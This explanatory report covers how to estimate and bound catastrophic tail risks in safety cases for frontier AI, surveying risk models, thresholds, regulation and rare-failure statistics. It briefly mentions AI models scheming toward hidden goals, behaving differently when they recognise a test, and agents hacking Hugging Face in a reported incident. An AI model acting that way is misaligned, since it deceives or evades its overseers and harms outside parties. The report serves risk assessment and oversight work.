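# Handling uncertain tail-risk estimates in safety cases for AI systems

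## What a tail-risk estimate is and why AI safety cases struggle with it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's first formal adoption to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The automotive, healthcare and aerospace industries have since adopted it, and developers of the most capable AI systems are now trying to use it too. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence during training that its models behave as intended. Two months earlier, in a statement in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company had called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard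 it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The probability of a catastrophe is usually the weakest number in such an argument. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and very harmful. A tail-risk estimate quantifies this risk, typically as the chance that an event of a given size happens within a given period. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a developer might have to show. In its example, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A limit of this kind, above which a developer or regulator will not let the activity proceed, is called an acceptance threshold. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why such risks are hard to estimate, since nobody can run an AI system for ten million years to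 count how often such an event occurs.

### Safety cases and risk models

Many safety cases follow a scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the system or the world. Evidence is test results, data or expert opinion, and arguments are the reasons the evidence supports the claims.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works through an example whose top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to harm, for instance by raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure. The developer cannot test this on real infrastructure, so it uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit planted weaknesses in software. If it scores no higher than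 the apprentice baseline, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide that help. The conclusion depends on the tasks resembling real attacks and on the list of scenarios being complete. Safety cases record such weak points as "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim.

Goemans and colleagues deliberately left any probability of harm out of this chain. They judged that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigor that did not exist. Their template is also least developed where the tail begins, with attacks unlike any seen before. For these, it relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if something new turns up. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting its claim about such attacks to the evidence.

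A risk model is a set of scenarios, each a chain of events leading from a source of danger to a harm, with likelihoods and severities attached. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI model that can write highly convincing phishing messages and is released without adequate safeguards. The scenario branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defenses detect the new method, and whether the attackers then compromise critical infrastructure. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along one branch gives the likelihood of its outcome, which could be a minor disruption or a widespread power failure.

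A developer who claims in a safety case to have identified and estimated all the key hazards can cite these scenarios and their figures as evidence. But Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that makes a credible argument for safety, and may never explore whole families of accidents. Proxy tasks add to the problem, because a capture-the-flag exercise only approximates a step in a real attack. Touzet and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has argued that trying to prove a system safe encourages confirmation bias.

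A risk model cannot replace a safety case either. It yields likelihoods and severities, but someone still has to argue that the inputs are credible and that the resulting risk is acceptable. Some useful evidence, such as a formal proof or compliance with a standard, doesn't correspond to any particular sequence of events, so it has no obvious place in the model's scenarios. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the safety-assurance tradition, want risk modeling and safety cases combined from the start of development. They argue that without systematic risk management to support it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps its own conclusion.

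### Chance, lack of knowledge and the choice of a figure

Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests. Which requests get through is a matter of chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. If the developer does not know whether the filter stops 99.9% of them or only 99%, that is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that further testing can reduce. Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend showing it separately by drawing a family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or data sources disagree. A single curve combines both kinds of uncertainty, so readers cannot tell them apart.

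Model error is the possibility that the risk model or the safety argument is itself wrong, as distinct from uncertainty about its inputs. More data reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but it does not by itself correct a wrong model. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points the analyst adds.

Because of this lack of knowledge, an analyst rarely has one probability to report. Take an invented case, in which the analyst considers three values for the chance that a system causes a catastrophe within a year:

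| Analyst's confidence that this value is right | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 32% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8% | 1 in 1,000 |

To find the median, start from the lowest value and add up the confidence until it reaches one half. Here the median is 1 in 1,000,000. Other percentiles work the same way with a different share, so the 90th percentile is 1 in 100,000 and the 95th is 1 in 1,000. The mean weights each value by the analyst's confidence in it:

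0.60 × 0.000001 + 0.32 × 0.00001 + 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.0000838, or about 1 in 12,000.

The mean is 84 times the median, and about 95% of the mean comes from the row in which the analyst has least confidence. With an acceptance threshold of 1 in 50,000, this system would pass on its median and 90th percentile but fail on its mean and 95th percentile. An analyst who gives a best estimate, a value meant neither to overstate nor to understate the risk, must therefore always say whether it is a mean or a median. For a decision about a single year, the mean is the analyst's overall probability of a catastrophe.

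The word "conservative" can also mislead. A conservative figure is one chosen so that an error is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The 90th percentile above is conservative in this sense, since the analyst is 92% confident that the true value is no higher, but it is only about an eighth of the mean.

Small probabilities of a bad situation dominate real arguments in the same way. The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* considers scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. In one of its optimistic scenarios, favorable evidence lowers the probability of scheming to around 3%. To reach an existential risk of 0.25%, the developer would then need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate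 why showing that a system is probably safe falls far short of a high-assurance case.

Value-at-risk, a measure used in finance, is a percentile of the loss, whereas the percentiles above describe an analyst's beliefs about a probability. For example, a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million means a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million that day. Touzet and colleagues note that value-at-risk gives no information about the worst 5% of cases. Similarly, a percentile of an uncertain probability doesn't show how high the values above it go. In the table, the 90th percentile would stay at 1 in 100,000 even if the last row were 1 in 10.

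### Why the tails of AI risk are so poorly constrained

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of an event even if it is rare. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the frequency of reactor core damage by breaking the accident down into initiating events and component failures. They estimate how often each of these occurs from historical data, component tests and expert judgment, then combine the frequencies. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that this method assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify in advance the ways a system can fail.

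That assumption is shaky for AI. Training creates a large model by fitting billions of numbers to data, not by designing each part, so the model has no equivalent of a pump or valve with its own failure rate. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), and some unexpected behavior emerges only under conditions close to deployment.

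There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Lesser incidents help a little. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from outside systems) alone. An incident like this can correct the estimate for one step in a scenario, but it gives little idea of how often the whole scenario would play out and cause mass casualties. To estimate how much AI adds to an existing danger, an analyst also needs to know how often the harm occurs without AI, and Touzet and colleagues observe that those data are scarce too.

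Tests fill only part of the gap. In a comment reproduced in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer describes problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Deliberately searching for such problems also has limits because, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly for those that trigger catastrophic behavior.

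Statistical methods often treat attempts at misuse as independent draws with a constant chance of success, but attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A hundred independent attempts would then produce a success about 1% of the time. If the attacker learns enough to double the chance after every twenty failures, the figure rises to about 6%. Touzet and colleagues warn that the simpler calculation understates the risk of an eventual breach in this way.

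AI systems also change, often within months. Fine-tuning alters a model's behavior, and so does new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update its model without notifying the companies that build on it. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer has to prepare a new case. Much of a developer's evidence is therefore about systems it has already modified or replaced.

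Capability tests are the most plentiful data in the field, but they measure a source of harm rather than harm itself. To link the two, Touzet and colleagues take a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. A capability score mainly helps estimate the first. If each of the other two could lie anywhere within a hundredfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a ten-thousandfold range, however good the test.

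Analysts usually fill in the missing factors with expert judgment. Touzet and colleagues describe a study by Murray (2025) in which cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This converts a benchmark score into a probability, but the probability is an opinion about a situation the experts have mostly not observed, and it covers only one step.

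### Upper bounds, floors and lower bounds

Three terms that sound alike do quite different work in a safety case:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | The true risk is at most this | "We are 95% confident that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" |
| Floor | The safety case may not claim less than this | "Whatever the model yields, the case must report at least 1 in 100,000 a year" |
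| Lower bound on the true risk | The true risk is at least this | "Known attacks already put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 a year or more" |

Only an upper bound on the risk gives assurance of safety, and that assurance is only as strong as the argument for the bound. Some upper bounds hold with certainty if their assumptions are true, while others hold at a stated level of confidence. A lower bound gives no assurance, because a risk proven to be at least 1 in 1,000,000 could still be 1 in 10.

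A floor is the lowest risk figure a developer may report, and setting one doesn't require claiming to know the true risk. Under the floor in the table, a developer whose model yields 1 in 1,000,000,000 must report 1 in 100,000, while a developer whose model yields 1 in 1,000 reports that figure unchanged. Some writers call a floor a "conservative lower bound", which can be confused with a lower bound on the true risk. The floor is conservative because it can raise the reported figure but never lower it. It does not show that the true risk is as low as the reported figure.

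Developers and regulators can respond in four ways when the data can't determine the size of a tail risk. They can bound the risk by replacing unknown quantities with the worst values the evidence permits. They can allow for model error by adding the probability that the model or argument is wrong, multiplied by the risk if it is. They can add a percentile margin, which is the gap between the best estimate and a high percentile of its uncertainty distribution. They can also set a floor, which is the lowest risk figure anyone may claim, even if the calculation gives a lower one.

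## What the estimate is compared with: thresholds, laws and developers' policies

An estimated risk of 1 in 12,000 a year can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only by comparing it with a limit. An analyst therefore needs to know which decision the estimate will inform before choosing a bound, a margin or a floor. If a regulator limits the yearly probability of a disaster, the analyst has to supply a probability. Under most current AI policies, the decision depends instead on what a model can do and which safeguards protect it, and may not involve a probability at all.

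### Limits on risk, capability and safeguards

A threshold can limit the probability of harm, specify a level of capability, or require a particular safeguard. In the table below, the first example is an illustration from Buhl and colleagues. The other two come from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Threshold | Example | What the developer has to show |
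|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | At most a 1 in 10,000,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people | The estimated risk is below the limit |
| Capability level | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | The model falls short of the level, or has the safeguards that the level requires |
| Required safeguard | Thousands of hours of attempts produce no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards in general | The safeguard passed the test |

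In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these state directly how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk it will accept, use that decision to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, and that these should play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

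For example, suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a certain kind of attack, and expects 20 groups a year to try. To stay within that limit, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. The company estimates the test score at which the model would give that much help and sets its capability threshold there. If 200 groups try, the limit per attempt falls to about 1 in 2,000,000, so the threshold should have been lower, even though the model and its score are the same.

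Choosing a capability threshold therefore still requires a tail-risk estimate, though reviewers may never see it. To check the threshold, they need the risk limit it is based on and the assumptions that connect the two.

Later work differs on whether to use probabilities. Goemans and colleagues left them out of their template. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which METR cites, starts from explicit risk tolerances, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is a million times the probability in Buhl and colleagues' example, although the harm is different and could be much smaller. The numbers are so far apart that there is no common standard to adopt.

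In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common benchmarks. Someone would still have to estimate how much danger a given score indicates.

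### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The drafters assumed this part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. It covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

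Measure 3.3 requires companies to model each of these risks with methods that are at least state of the art, starting from written scenarios. Measure 3.4 then requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", a numerical range or a probability distribution, so a company can comply without giving a numerical probability. If it does give one, Measure 3.4 doesn't require it to state whether the figure is a mean, a median or a high percentile.

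Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the main risks, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company may add risk estimates to the definitions. It must then justify why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The final text therefore requires the capability tiers to be measurable, but the step from a tier to an acceptable level of risk rests on the company's own argument. This is looser than the duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies.

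The same measure requires a safety margin, which is a deliberate gap between the assessed level of risk or capability and the level judged unacceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and must allow for several kinds of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. Companies can also consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past.
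- The safeguards may fail, because someone circumvents them or switches them off.

This is a sensible list, and it includes part of the model error described in the previous section. But Measure 4.1 sets neither a size nor a unit for the margin. One company could stop at three quarters of a dangerous test score, while another could multiply its estimated risk by ten. Both could call the result an appropriate margin, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing them. The measure also leaves companies to decide how to combine separate risks into an overall one, which is hard if one estimate is "moderate" and another is a percentage.

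The reporting duties in Commitment 7 may be more useful to a reviewer than the acceptance rule. A company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also report its risk estimates and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or a serious incident materially undermines the justification and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

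### METR's example procedure

METR describes how a company might apply the Code routinely. In the November 2025 version, the company runs quick tests throughout development, for example each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for gains in efficiency) doubles, and before the model receives new tools. It then runs a full assessment before release. The results determine the model's tier, and each tier has required safeguards.

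A model that solves eight-hour hacking challenges half the time reaches the first cyber tier. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber capabilities, and monitor for criminal use. At the second tier, which begins at 40-hour challenges, the company must restrict these capabilities to highly vetted users.

The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had treated those models as possibly dangerous enough to need extra protection. Under METR's template, a company presumes that any model whose scores on biological benchmarks are similar to theirs has reached the tier for chemical and biological weapons, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. Uncertainty therefore leads to more safeguards, and the company does not need a precise measurement or an estimate of the probability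 of an attack.

The template gives less guidance on the size of the safety margin. METR's August 2025 text repeats the Code's list of errors. It suggests basing the allowance for weak testing on historical precedent and considering the probability that someone circumvents the safeguards, but gives no formula for combining them. The tiers are also judgment calls. Between August and November, METR raised one criterion for its AI research tier from machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours to projects that take 40, and called for stronger security. METR cautions that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

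### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets these thresholds for harm but no probability at which a risk becomes material.

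The law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", a provision METR quotes in its template. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to commission an independent audit.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning behind this approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Officials can thus question a developer in California about its tail-risk estimate, even though the developer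 doesn't have to meet a legal limit on the risk. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

California may soon go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). He had recently signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Outside reviewers would make it harder for a company to choose its own inputs and then accept its own result. But they will need to know what level of risk is acceptable, which the state has not yet decided.

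### How developers state their conclusions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports under the policy it adopted in February 2026. In the system cards for its 2026 models, it rates risks in words such as "very low" and "low". In a pilot report from 2025, it judged the risk of sabotage by its models "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic acknowledges some remaining doubt with these phrases, but a reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, or whether it allows for errors in the assessment itself.

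OpenAI's main policy uses capability levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as enough to create unprecedented new ones. Before deployment, a system at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI can test whether a model has reached a level, but it also has to judge how small the remaining risk must be.

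In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) later confirmed the Critical rating.

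"Cannot rule out" is a conservative rule, since doubt about a capability leads to more protection. But the phrase could cover a 2% or a 60% chance that the model has reached the level, and these would give very different estimates of the risk. The rule also doesn't determine whether the added safeguards are good enough.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. As The Indian Express pointed out, these guidelines cover only that kind of training, not deployment. They recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.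 They also recommend that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Such a limit is useful for tail risk because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

OpenAI's November post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, when they are less certain that the model behaves as intended, they rely more on isolation and monitoring. This process accounts for uncertainty, but "sufficient" is a verbal judgment, and two reviewers could mean quite different probabilities by it.

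A company may also define the risk in more than one way. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements, and it notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An analyst who calculates the probability of a catastrophe under one definition can't assume that the figure also applies under the other.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels, which it divides into "critical" and "tracked". Under it, the company assesses the inherent risk, mitigates it, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether to accept it. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dealt with uncertainty partly through early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds were meant to leave a buffer before a model reached a critical level. A safety case usually needs an estimate of the residual risk, which capability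 tests alone can't supply.

### Numerical thresholds in other industries

Regulators in older industries have attached numbers to the risks they will accept. These examples come from guidance by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many large dams:

| Industry | What the figure limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Increase in the frequency of core damage from a change to a plant | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
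| Nuclear power | Increase in the frequency of a large early release of radiation from such a change | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Aviation | Each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |
| Dams | Failure of a dam | 1 in 10,000 per year |

The nuclear regulator does not normally consider changes that exceed its limits, while the Bureau of Reclamation treats its figure as a guideline above which the case for reducing the risk grows stronger.

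Federal aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". On its own, that phrase is no more precise than "very low", but the regulator's guidance defines it with a number, so manufacturers and inspectors know what it means. An AI developer could define its own verbal ratings in the same way, even if its estimates were much less certain.

The probability of a failure depends on how much use the estimate covers. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the limit for one failure condition has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance per year of suffering that failure. For a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, the chance is about 3 in 1,000 per year. Similarly, a safety case for an AI system has to specify whether its estimate covers one conversation, one customer's deployment or every copy of the model for a year.

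The Bureau of Reclamation's second guideline for dams, 0.001 expected deaths per dam per year, allows a closer comparison with the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' example. For a failure that kills 1,000 people, that means a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 per year. The AI threshold, 1 in 10,000,000, is ten times stricter for an event of that size. But the dam guideline applies to a single dam, and nobody has settled whether the AI equivalent is a model, a company or the whole industry.

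In the nuclear guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.174 also tells analysts to start by comparing the mean with the limit, while considering the uncertainty around the mean. Under that rule, the analyst in the earlier invented case could not rely on the much lower median.

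## How far tests and data can bound a rare failure

A developer who must show that a risk is below a numerical limit would ideally support the claim with data. The simplest way is to run the system many times and count the failures. If there are none, that limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't prove the rate is zero.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Let p be the chance that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

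(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds a few dozen. For 100 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
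| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives an example of how little a small sample can rule out. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot study cited independent verification of its central claim, but the upper bound on the share of such papers that do is still 27.8%.

The 95% is how often the method gives a bound above the true rate, not the probability that the true rate is below this particular bound. That probability also depends on what the analyst believed before the tests.

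Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and that rate would still allow 1,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. This much use is realistic, since *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. To bound the expected number of failures in deployment below one, a developer needs about three times as many failure-free trials as there will be uses.

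A single failure in three million trials would raise the bound only to about 1 in 630,000. The developer would lose more evidence by then retraining the model to fix the problem because, strictly speaking, the new model's trial count starts at zero.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce a failure. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates together. The multiplication is valid only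 if the versions fail independently, which tests can't confirm at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and an engineer has no other useful evidence about it, it has only about a one-half chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has completed a million conversations without failing has roughly even odds of failing at least once in the next million.

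Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

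An AI developer can run tests much faster than a carmaker can drive test miles. Three million short prompts are affordable, and even three million eight-hour tasks would take 10,000 parallel copies only about 100 days. But the limits in safety cases can be far stricter than one in a million per use. If any of a billion daily uses could independently trigger the catastrophe in Buhl and colleagues' example, their limit of 1 in 10,000,000 per year allows a chance of about 3 in 10^19 per use. Confirming this with failure-free trials would take about 30 million years at a billion uses a day.

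Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can establish the failure rate of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. A developer can still bound the failure rate on a specified set of inputs, so the safety case has to define that set.

### Making rare failures easier to observe

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

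Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

For example, suppose that 1 in 10 of the unsafe model's answers is harmful, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. A set of 500 samples from the unsafe model would contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones. In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary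 sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem more likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the answers that end up harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, even if the predictions about which answers will turn harmful are poor, though poor predictions make a single run less precise.

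Both methods use the model's internal activations, so an outside reviewer can't apply them without access to those activations. They also estimate the chance of failure for a given prompt, but a safety case has to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the test prompts that came closest to causing a failure to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in deployment will be. The approach comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. It has five steps:

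1. For each of m test prompts, estimate the probability p that the model produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all prompts that would score higher as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

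In the invented example below, the first two rows come from tests and the rest are calculated from the line. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third.

| Number of prompts | Harm probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 (1 in 1,000,000) | Tests |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 (1 in 10,000) | Tests |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 (about 1 in 460) | Forecast |
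| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 (about 1 in 60) | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Errors were much lower in a smaller but more realistic experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

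The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is clearly better than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But a figure that is too low a third of the time is a best estimate, and a safety case can't present it as a 95% upper bound. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment prompts from the same source and no attackers who adapt. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion in deployment would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude.

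*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why the forecast can fail. The forecast holds only if the points stay close to a straight line far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that will score highest in deployment. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 belongs to some especially dangerous kind. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million would include about ten. If the test set includes none, the line describes only the safer prompts and the forecast is too low.

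They found the same error with toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The harm in that experiment was only an offensive first word, but the result is a strong reason for caution when using the method with a small or unusually polite test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two simple settings, a simulated grid with rare traps and a game in which a language model must not reveal a password. The idea is promising, but a developer would still need to check that the training carries over to kinds of input it did not cover.

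### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling can't help if the search never finds an input that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center has therefore looked for ways to calculate the probability from a model's internal structure. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal measurements are all too high at once. If each is too high 1% of the time and they vary independently, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure directly by sampling. But this result depends on independence, because if the 20 measurements were always too high at the same time, the probability would be 1 in 100.

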